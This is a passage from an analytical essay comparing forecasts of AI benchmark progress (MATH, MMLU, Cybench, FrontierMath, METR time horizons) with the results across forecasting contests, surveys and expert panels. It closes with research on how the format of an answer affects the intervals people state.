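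The crowd's forecast for MATH got slightly worse over time. The median was 74% in July 2022 and, according to Metaculus, 76.3% at closing, while the record was 69.6%. Some forecasters may have expected the 78.2% from Lightman and colleagues to count, but it was disqualified. Comparing contests therefore requires checking when each forecast was made and whether the answer was already public.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

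From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The participants worked through four stages and answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the whole century. The institute explains that it rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

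By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had results. The institute's later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result on each of four AI questions. QuALITY is a reading test with multiple-choice questions about long passages. The olympiad question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

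| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH record | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU record | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY record | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are most likely the chances forecasters gave to a record at least as high as the one achieved. They can hardly be probabilities of the exact score, since 21.4% would be very high for a single value. If so, a calibrated forecaster's figures should average 50% over many questions, because results should fall evenly across the forecast percentiles. The superforecasters' average of 9.7% is far below that, and the experts' 24.6% is also low.

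The published accounts disagree about which date the benchmark forecasts were for. In its posts on X, Forecasting Research Institute wrote that participants had predicted scores "by June 2025". *AI forecasting two years in* lists the tournament's forecasts as being for 2024 and 2030. The figures fit 2024 better. The experts' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 95%, so they should have given only about a 5% chance to a record of 94.8%, the level reached by January 2025. The 21.4% probability suggests a lower record from some months earlier. This isn't conclusive, because the two figures may average the experts' individual forecasts in different ways. If 2024 is right, the forecasters were looking less than two years ahead, rather than almost three.

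The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were much lower than their final ones. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva reached that summer. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, they had failed to foresee Minerva, or perhaps had run out of time to revise. The experts' early forecasts were higher, possibly because they had heard of the result in time. One participant later cited Hypermind's forecast of 12.7%, when the actual score was 50.3%, as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

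This revision followed a published result. Discussion seems to have changed forecasters' views much less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views on existential threats in four months, although both had reasons to share their best arguments. When forecasters did change their views, they didn't always do so in the right direction. According to a reader's comment on the Planned Obsolescence post, the experts lowered their forecasts of the cost of the most expensive AI training run after talking to the superforecasters. Both groups ended up expecting only $100 million to $180 million in 2030, while the blog's author expected more than $1 billion by 2025.

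### Experts against superforecasters

On all four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcome a probability at least twice as high as the superforecasters did. The rest of the tournament makes it less clear that knowledge of the field beats general forecasting skill.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts did better on AI, so they must have done worse on other topics, and they did do worse on climate technology.

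| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Progress in AI was faster than either group expected, so the experts were closer, but progress in climate technology was slower, so they were further off. Optimism about technology could explain all of these results, even if the experts had no special insight into AI. The experts may have differed from question to question, but the pattern is a reason not to conclude from the AI results that experts generally forecast better than superforecasters.

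Experts have also forecast AI progress badly in other settings. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 and again in mid-2022 when AI would reach various milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, the first survey was fairly well calibrated overall, although progress was slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language. In the second, respondents thought it would take years before AI could write a school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so within months. *AI forecasting two years in* suggests two reasons why the tournament's experts did better. Researchers who volunteer for a forecasting contest may be better at it than their colleagues, and people think harder about a formal forecast with a small reward than about a casual remark.

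The typical expert or superforecaster did not beat either of the two simple algorithms that the Forecasting Research Institute used for comparison, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits such algorithms. On MATH, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters, but the median still did not clearly beat the extended trend.

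### Was the centre wrong, or the width?

A forecast's median and width can be wrong separately, and in these contests they were. The clearest case of a forecast that was too narrow was MMLU in 2022, when Hypermind's median was 57.1% and the result of 67.5% was above the 90% interval. If the distribution was roughly normal in log-odds, its standard deviation was less than 0.27, whereas the typical errors in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues were equivalent to 0.4 to 0.5. With a more realistic standard deviation of 0.5, the result would have been at about the 81st percentile, inside the 90% interval, even with the median ten points too low.

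The same remedy would not have been enough on MATH. Even a standard deviation of 0.8, the year-ahead error used in the previous section's example, would have given only about a 1 in 130 chance of a score of 50.3% or more. To put the result at the 95th percentile without moving the median, a forecaster would have needed a standard deviation of about 1.2 and an upper limit of 50%, when the record was 6.9%. That would have looked far too cautious in 2021, though the LAMBADA record had already jumped almost as far as the MATH record was about to. Adding a separate scenario for a sudden jump, with a modest probability, would have been easier to defend.

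The forecasts in the persuasion tournament missed mainly because their medians were too far from the results. For MATH and MMLU, the experts' distributions were narrower than the superforecasters' from the median to the 95th percentile, but the experts gave the results higher probabilities because their medians were higher. The superforecasters gave the two results probabilities of 9.3% and 7.2%, so both fell within their 95th percentile. Only the olympiad gold was clearly in the far tail.

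By a rough calculation, a wider forecast would have helped the superforecasters little on MATH. If their distribution is treated as a normal curve, the result was at the 91st percentile, or 1.32 standard deviations above the centre. Doubling the curve's width would halve that number of standard deviations but also halve the curve's peak height, so the probability density at the result would be almost unchanged.

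| Change to the superforecasters' forecast | Effect on the log score, MATH | Effect on the log score, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the width, same centre | −0.04 | +0.11 |
| Same width, centre moved up until the result is at the experts' percentile | +0.56 | +0.84 |

The width of the forecasts mattered more for extreme scores. Steinhardt had also forecast the MATH record for 2024, with a median of 80.7%, almost the same as the experts' 80%. His 95th percentile was 97.5%, against their 95%. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that the record would exceed 95%, but only a 7% chance that it would exceed 97.5%. Steinhardt attributed the difference between his forecast and the experts' to practice, since most beginners make such intervals too narrow. The experts' 95th percentile turned out to be high enough, since the record was still only 94.8% at the start of 2025.

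### Why so few independent tests?

Forecasters guessed too low on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad, but these misses are not four independent pieces of evidence, because all four results depend on how good language models are. Calibrated forecasters would see all four results fall in the top fifth of their distributions one time in 625 if the questions were unrelated, but one time in five if one cause decided them all.

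Real benchmarks lie somewhere in between. If n results are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With four results and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.6. With a hundred results it is still just under 2, because additional benchmarks of the same kind mostly repeat what the first few showed.

Correlation between the four results makes the tournament weaker evidence against its forecasters. The probabilities they gave should have averaged 50%. If the results were independent, the standard error of that average would be about 14 points, and the superforecasters' 9.7% would be 2.8 standard errors too low, which would be hard to attribute to bad luck. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 23 points and the shortfall is only 1.8 standard errors. The experts' shortfall drops from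 1.8 standard errors to 1.1, well within what chance could produce. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and with four results these figures are rough, but any positive correlation would weaken the evidence.

The contests also overlap. MATH and MMLU appeared in both the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament, and one model, GPT-4, set both records in June 2023. Some people took part in both contests, and at least one of them read Steinhardt's reviews while forecasting. A forecaster who adds up the misses from 2022, 2023 and 2024 is therefore largely counting the rise of language models several times.

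The vision benchmarks in the Hypermind contest are more independent of all this, and their 2022 forecasts missed by only 2 and 4 points, in opposite directions. Raising every AI forecast after the surprising MATH result would have made the adversarial CIFAR-10 forecast less accurate.

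## Have forecasts made since late 2024 done better?

The AI Digest survey for 2025 came closer to the results than the contests of 2021 and 2022 did. Two of its five median benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. But most members of a standing expert panel that made forecasts in late 2025 and 2026 still expected too little progress.

AI Digest found its 421 respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had at most five years of experience. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Few groups expect AI to advance that fast, so the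 results don't show how well typical AI researchers or superforecasters would have done.

Expecting fast progress did not clearly improve forecasts. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but their average score was slightly worse (−0.014 compared with +0.059). The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

### How close the medians were

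| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Miss | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | not applicable |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20 points | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | +0.03 |

Across the four benchmarks scored in percent, the survey's root-mean-square miss was 0.65 in log-odds, compared with 1.0 for Hypermind's four forecasts for June 2022. But each figure depends heavily on one benchmark. The survey's miss falls to 0.46 without Cybench, and Hypermind's falls to 0.29 without MATH. The survey therefore did better only because none of its misses was as large as Hypermind's on MATH. Hypermind's forecasters were more accurate on the remaining benchmarks, though these were not the same benchmarks as the survey's.

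The worst miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Epoch AI read the few dozen written rationales and found two likely reasons. Some respondents had judged the tasks to be hard without extrapolating from past scores. Many also expected developers to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. But the result came from a developer, Anthropic, which reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up, as Planned Obsolescence notes.

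The survey's outdated starting value, 35% instead of 45%, probably also contributed. The median respondent expected a gain of 1.11 in log-odds. Adding the same gain to 45% gives 71%, which would have cut the miss by almost half.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Respondents argued that its tasks suit reasoning models, that developers try especially hard to do well on it, and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Many therefore forecast a score near 90%, where they expected faulty tasks to stop progress. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the record stayed near 81%.

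Epoch AI had found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run, which makes the result less puzzling. To set a record of 88%, a single system would have had to solve slightly more problems than all those models combined. The record did reach 87.6% by April 2026, so the median was only about four months early as a forecast of the date.

For OSWorld, respondents disagreed about what made the tasks hard. Those with high forecasts saw ordinary engineering problems that more time and effort would solve. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks required a good understanding of images, which language models often lack. Epoch AI considers the second view overstated because a system can do much of the test without the graphical interface, though probably few people knew this at the time. The size of the miss also depends on which version of the result is used.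 With the 66.3% that AI Digest first entered, the median forecast would have been only 6.3 points too low.

The close forecast on RE-Bench involved some luck. Gemini 3 Pro scored the 1.13, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. Still, 1.1 was a bold forecast when the record was about 0.6. Human experts given eight hours per task had a median score of 0.66 and a 90th percentile of 1.22, so respondents expected AI systems to get close to the best people within a year. Those who forecast 1.2 or more mentioned that the tasks give fast feedback, which makes it easy to train models on them. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave hardly any reasons, and one called the number a naive guess.

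### The announcement of o3

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so people who answered in early December knew less than those who answered in January. The announcement mattered most for FrontierMath, where the reported record jumped from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around "30%" below the final result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterward. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% was already above the earlier median. The two medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%.

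The overall median of 40% was within a point of the result, but early forecasts were typically far too low and later ones somewhat too high. The median's accuracy therefore depended on how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement. If everyone had answered in January, it would have been about 10 points too high.

Epoch AI's analyst concludes that forecasters, himself included, reacted slightly too strongly to o3. In May 2025 he expected the record to pass 50% by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% was reasonable. He reasoned that about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of both would score around 75%. He now thinks these levels don't separate what AI systems can solve from what they can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

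The January median may also have been high because the survey form gave a starting score of 24%, based on OpenAI's claim, instead of Epoch AI's 18.7%. The median forecast of 51% is a gain of 1.19 in log-odds from 24%. The same gain from 18.7% gives 43%, about 2 points above the actual result. Respondents may therefore have judged the pace of progress almost correctly but started from a score that Epoch's tests did not reproduce.

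Knowing about o3 helped people do well in the survey as a whole. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one of its staff, Thomas Larsen, came 16th out of 413 and 14th among the 275 who answered after the announcement. Only two of the top 16 had therefore answered before it, whereas a third of all ranked respondents had, which would lead us to expect about five. One of the two was the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third. (The ranking also covers questions about revenue, risk levels and public opinion, so it doesn't measure benchmark forecasts alone.)

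### The crowd and the fitted model

In February 2025, a few weeks after the survey closed, Pimpale and colleagues made their statistical forecasts for three of the same benchmarks. Where they made a high-elicitation forecast, the table shows that one, because those forecasts come closest to predicting the record.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Fitted model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
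| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.13 |

The model was closer on the first two benchmarks, by 1 and 4 points, but it started slightly later and did not have to rely on the survey's outdated Cybench record. Respondents were much closer on RE-Bench, but the model's low-elicitation forecast was not meant to predict the record.

The crowd and the model missed in the same direction on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, which is not surprising because both were extrapolating from much the same public scores. Averaging two forecasts helps most when one is too high and the other too low. Here the average would have been 87.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 64% on Cybench, no better than the model's forecasts alone.

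Three benchmarks are too few to decide whether a crowd or a fitted curve is generally better. But hundreds of people, many with detailed reasons for their numbers, ended up within a few points of a curve fitted without those reasons. A forecaster with one day could therefore get most of the accuracy from the curve and use the remaining time to check the starting value.

### Did the 80% intervals contain 80% of the results?

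Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each forecast. Fewer than 40% of those who answered a benchmark question did so.

| Benchmark | Forecasts | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 380 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 345 | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 353 | 132 | 76.5% |

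Together, 557 of the 684 intervals, or 81%, contained the result. This is weak evidence of good calibration because the intervals were for only five results. If everyone had given the same interval for Cybench, the share for that benchmark would have been either 0% or 100%, whatever the quality of the forecast. Taken at face value, the 81% suggests almost perfect calibration and is much better than in the Hypermind contest, where two of four results fell outside the 90% intervals.

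An example shows how much the share can vary even when every forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose the result differs from the crowd's centre with a standard deviation of 1, and individual best guesses scatter around that centre with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each forecaster gives an interval extending 1.43 on either side of their own guess, just wide enough to contain the result 80% of the time over many questions.

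| Distance of the result from the crowd's centre | Share of intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 99% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 1.5 | 45% |
| 2 | 13% |

The 70% on Cybench and the 87% on SWE-bench Verified each depend on a single result, so they don't show that respondents were overconfident on one or too cautious on the other. These percentages varied even more across the survey's other numerical questions. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (their December 2025 revenue multiplied by 12) was $16 billion. The result was $30.4 billion, and only 57.7% of 111 intervals contained it.

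FrontierMath is more informative, because the result fell almost exactly on the median. In the example, nearly every interval would contain such a result, but in the survey almost a quarter missed it. Many respondents must have given intervals that were narrow compared with how much the group disagreed. The o3 announcement probably explains much of this. People who answered before it had reason to think a record of 40% was very unlikely, and if they made up a third of those who gave intervals, they could account for most of the 31 misses. RE-Bench, where o3 made less difference, also had 20 misses on a result close to the median.

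Testing one person's calibration requires that person's intervals for many separate results, and five are too few. Even if the five benchmarks were unrelated, all five results would fall within a perfectly calibrated respondent's intervals only 33% of the time, and three or fewer would do so 26% of the time. Epoch AI points out that the scores are correlated, which makes them even weaker evidence about any one respondent's calibration.

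The people who gave intervals may also have been more careful than those who didn't. For OSWorld, Epoch AI did not say whether the 85.8% still applied after the correction to 72.6%. The corrected figure is further from the median, so the true coverage could be lower.

### The expert panel

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. The benchmark forecasts from its first year were mostly too low.

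The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts that its panel made between 20 November and 20 December 2025. On the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected a record of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. Panellists disagreed widely about the long run, however, and the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

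The jump looks less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader pointed out in a comment under the institute's post that this set had only 15 hard problems. Earlier, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the experts' 14% amounted to about two problems.

With such a small set, luck can greatly affect the record. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 right about 5% of the time, so luck alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5.2's score. But several developers test several models, the website keeps publishing new sets, and the record is the highest of all these scores. So someone who expects the best model to solve 14% of problems on average should forecast a record well above 14%.

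Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, later checked his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He gives a LiveCodeBench Pro record of 53% for the end of 2025, considerably above the institute's figure, though the two may refer to different problem sets. His forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above the panel's average but too low by either figure.

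His forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, again higher than most of the panel's. The record was already about 40% at the end of 2025, and Todd puts it at 94% by September 2026. Some of the later gain came from Epoch AI correcting faulty problems in June, but the panel's forecasts were already too low before then. Seven months before Todd joined the panel, the AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. How much forecasts have improved since the earlier contests therefore depends on whose we look at.

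Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought in percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, he writes, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. The two gains are also roughly equal in log-odds, at 0.71 and 0.81. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his forecasts became more accurate.

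In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast what the record for METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours. The new record was above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

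The medians implied much slower growth than METR had recently measured. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings, and the survey began 255 days before the end of the year, so the experts in effect expected the horizon to double every seven months. METR had originally estimated that rate for the whole period since 2019. If the horizon had doubled every 131 days, as in METR's trend since 2023, it would have reached 5.8 hours. (METR measured that trend for the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon may grow at a similar rate.) Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he considered his forecast on track.

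The panel expected even slower progress in its longer-range forecasts. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. The horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, so it would reach eight hours by early 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months. The superforecasters' median was 2028. In the persuasion tournament, the experts had expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters, so neither group always expects faster progress.

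Some well-known forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project compared the scenario AI 2027 with events in 2025 and found that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update from July 2026, which used more data, raised this to about 75%. At that pace, a development the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take 16 months. The result also depends on the averaging method. In the original comparison, averaging over individual predictions rather than categories of predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%.

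In early 2026, AI Futures Project's forecasters nevertheless came to expect faster progress. In its update for the first quarter, AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. His reasons included METR's new task set and its results for three recent models.

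### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third in the 2025 survey even though she overestimated the record on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, but probably around 40 hours in reality.

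The record at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Since 2019 the horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Like Todd, Cotra compromised between the long trend and the recent one, raising this to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster.

Less than two months later, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, judged the forecast much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she did not take this very uncertain figure literally. But of the 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler to precise specifications, work that would take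 a person weeks or months.

She now guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Reaching 100 hours from Opus 4.6's 12 hours requires just over three doublings, or one about every three and a half months. If the upper half of her January forecast followed a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, she had then given a horizon over 100 hours about a 1% chance.

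One new model should rarely change a forecast that much, so the January distribution was probably too narrow. The data available that month would have supported a wider one, since METR's three trends give about 22 to 120 hours at the end of 2026, compared with her 15 to 40. Giving the fastest trend a weight of one quarter would have put well over 10% of the probability above 100 hours.

Cotra also gave a reason why the horizon might grow faster than any of these trends. A one-hour programming task is hard to divide, because each step depends on the one before. A project that takes a person several months can usually be split into pieces that different people do in parallel. If that is true of most long projects, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete much longer ones by handing the parts to copies of itself. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month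 project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The argument makes very long horizons more plausible but includes no estimate of when agents will reach them.

She forecast a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score was then 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast almost exactly matched the trend. She calculated that a score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the original three tiers of FrontierMath, but she lowered her FrontierMath forecast to about 80% because progress usually slows near the top. Todd gives a score of 94% for September, which is already well above both numbers, although here too the corrected problems account for part of the difference.

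In August, Cotra checked ten more of her forecasts, each about a particular task (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had given five tasks about an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and five harder ones about 20%. Among the easier tasks, several AI systems had already earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. AI systems could probably also make a simple visual novel from a short description. Of the harder tasks, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was arguably within reach. Nobody had yet reported an AI system organising a wedding, for example.

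Cotra estimates that AI systems are reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. She expected them to complete about four easier tasks and one harder task by December. By mid-August they had completed about three easier tasks and, on a generous reading, one harder task. These counts alone don't prove that her probabilities were too low. She also warns that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI systems than most work.

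### The AI Digest survey for 2026

AI Digest and AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, asking about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and other topics. The survey closed on 25 January, before Claude Opus 4.6 appeared, so respondents had roughly the same information as Cotra did that month. Comparing their forecasts with the results at the end of the year will show whether many of them also forecast too low a horizon.

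People on the prediction market Manifold have been betting on copies of some of the questions. The prices reflect traders' opinions, not the survey's responses, and traders can react to new models. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* had these prices in April:

| Highest index score in 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 160 | 4% |
| 160 to 165 | 6% |
| 165 to 170 | 18% |
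| 170 to 175 | 28% |
| 175 to 180 | 26% |
| 180 to 185 | 11% |
| 185 or more | 8% |

If the probability within each range is evenly spread, the median is about 174, five points above Cotra's forecast of 169, which falls at about the 24th percentile. Traders expected a gain of about 20 points over the year, compared with 15.5 if the existing trend continued. They also had to allow for changes to the index itself, because the judge may adjust the scores or declare the outcome ambiguous if Epoch AI revises its method.

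For METR's time horizons, the survey asked how fast the record would double instead of how long it would be. In March, prices in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of about 3.9 months, with an 18% chance of less than three months and a 5% chance of more than seven. The answer comes from a line fitted to the record-setting models of a 12-month period, so a single lucky or unlucky measurement at the end of the year matters less than it would in a question about the longest horizon.

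The fitted line also means the question will have an answer even if METR stops publishing horizons because its tasks have become too easy. One trader calculated that the line would then use the seven record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and give a doubling time of 3.7 months. Forecasters therefore have to consider both how many measurements METR will add and how quickly AI will improve.

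## How does the answer form change the uncertainty people state?

AI Digest asked respondents for a best guess and let them add an 80% interval. Manifold's traders bet on score ranges that the question's creator had set in advance. Most answer forms record only part of a person's probability distribution, so the same beliefs can look more or less certain depending on the form.

### What each form records

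In the earlier example, the benchmark's record was 40%, and the forecaster gave a 10% chance to no new record, 80% to ordinary progress and 10% to a jump. The table shows how much of that forecast each of six answer forms would preserve.

| Form | Who has used it | What the example forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One adjustable bell curve | Hypermind | A single peak near 69%, with no separate stall or jump |
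| Several weighted curves | Metaculus | Nearly the whole forecast, with the stall as a very narrow curve at 40% |
| 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 59%, 69% and 77% |
| A best guess and an optional 80% interval | AI Digest | 69%, with a range of 40% to 85% |
| Bins (here ten points wide) | Manifold | 15% between 40% and 50%, 5% above 90%, the rest in between |
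| A yes/no question about passing 90% | Cotra, for her ten tasks | 5% |

The three percentiles describe the middle half of the forecast and leave out the tails. The narrow normal curve and the t curve from the MATH example would look almost the same in this form, despite their very different tails. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected only these percentiles on questions about quantities, so readers can't tell how likely the panel thought an extreme score was.

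Bins show how much probability a forecaster gives to very low and very high scores, but they can hide the chance that the record doesn't change. In the example, 11 of the 15 percentage points in the lowest bin are for the record staying at exactly 40%. A question writer can fix this by adding a bin for "no new record". Several yes/no questions with different thresholds contain the same information as bins, as long as the answers are consistent. Someone who answers them separately may give a 20% chance to passing 80% and a 25% chance to passing 85%, which can't both be right. Bins whose probabilities must add up to 100% prevent this mistake.

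### Hypermind's limit on width

In the 2021 contest, Hypermind's forecasters adjusted a single curve, and on some questions the site limited the curve's standard deviation. This limit is an obvious possible cause of the misses on MATH and MMLU.

Eli Lifland ran into the limit on standard deviation when forecasting MMLU and wrote in his notes, "Why is the max SD so low???" He later put a 40% chance on his 90% interval having missed the MMLU result only because of the limit, and thought the same might be true of the crowd's interval. This is plausible because a normal curve centred on the crowd's median of 57.1% needs a standard deviation of 6.3 points for its 90% interval to reach the result of 67.5%. A forecaster with that median who wanted to enter eight points but could enter only five would have missed the result because of the limit.

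On MATH, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 23 points. A normal curve that wide, centred on 12.7%, would put 29% of its probability below zero, so few people would have entered it even without a limit. Lifland had not reached the limit on this question, and he doubted that more freedom to choose the curve's shape would have saved his forecast.

Weighted curves would have let a forecaster allow for a jump with a much smaller loss of score elsewhere, though the forecaster would have had to think of the jump first. Giving 10% of the weight to a second curve, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 10, would have raised the narrow normal curve's log score at 50.3% from −30.8 to −5.5 and lowered it by only 0.11 at 12.7%.

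The Samotsvety forecasters, who had no such limit, didn't expect the jump either. They gave roughly a 25% chance to a record of 50.3% or more by 2026. Since a record can't fall, to be consistent they could not have given a higher chance for mid-2022. Spreading the 25% evenly over about five years would have put about 5% in the first year. Steinhardt had paid them well, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

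The limit may therefore explain why the MMLU result in 2022 fell just outside the interval, but it explains little of the miss on MATH. It also can't explain medians that were too low, such as Hypermind's for MMLU in 2023.

### Asking for each end separately

People usually state intervals that are too narrow, even when nothing limits the width. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, note that 90% intervals typically contain the truth about 50% of the time. They asked information technology professionals and students in San Diego for intervals about both the technology industry and the students' university. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the truth about as often as the non-experts' intervals did. A panel of AI researchers may therefore give better medians than other people without having better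 coverage.

People's intervals can contain the truth more often when they are asked for each bound separately. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked some people for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the answer. They asked others for a number with a 90% chance of being below the answer, and then for a number with a 90% chance of being above it. Both versions describe an 80% interval, but the ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57% of the time, which is still far below 80%. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman suggested that people draw on more evidence when they produce each bound on its own.

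Asking for the two ends of a range separately didn't make the range more likely to contain the result in an experiment by Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. They asked 103 people in Pittsburgh to forecast the high temperature a month ahead in three forms: a 90% interval, separate 5th and 95th percentiles, and probabilities for nine temperature bins. The 90% intervals and the ranges between the separate percentiles each contained the result 74% of the time. The ranges from separate percentiles were wider on average (33°F compared with 24°F), but a few people who gave extremely wide ranges account for part of the difference.

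### Filling in every bin

Bins did better than the other two forms. To compare them with ordinary intervals, Haran and colleagues turned each person's bins into a 90% interval. They started with the most probable bin, added neighbouring bins until the total was close to 90%, then added just enough of the next bin to reach 90%.

| Participants | What they estimated | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of intervals from bins |
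|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| 116 | Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| 334 | Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

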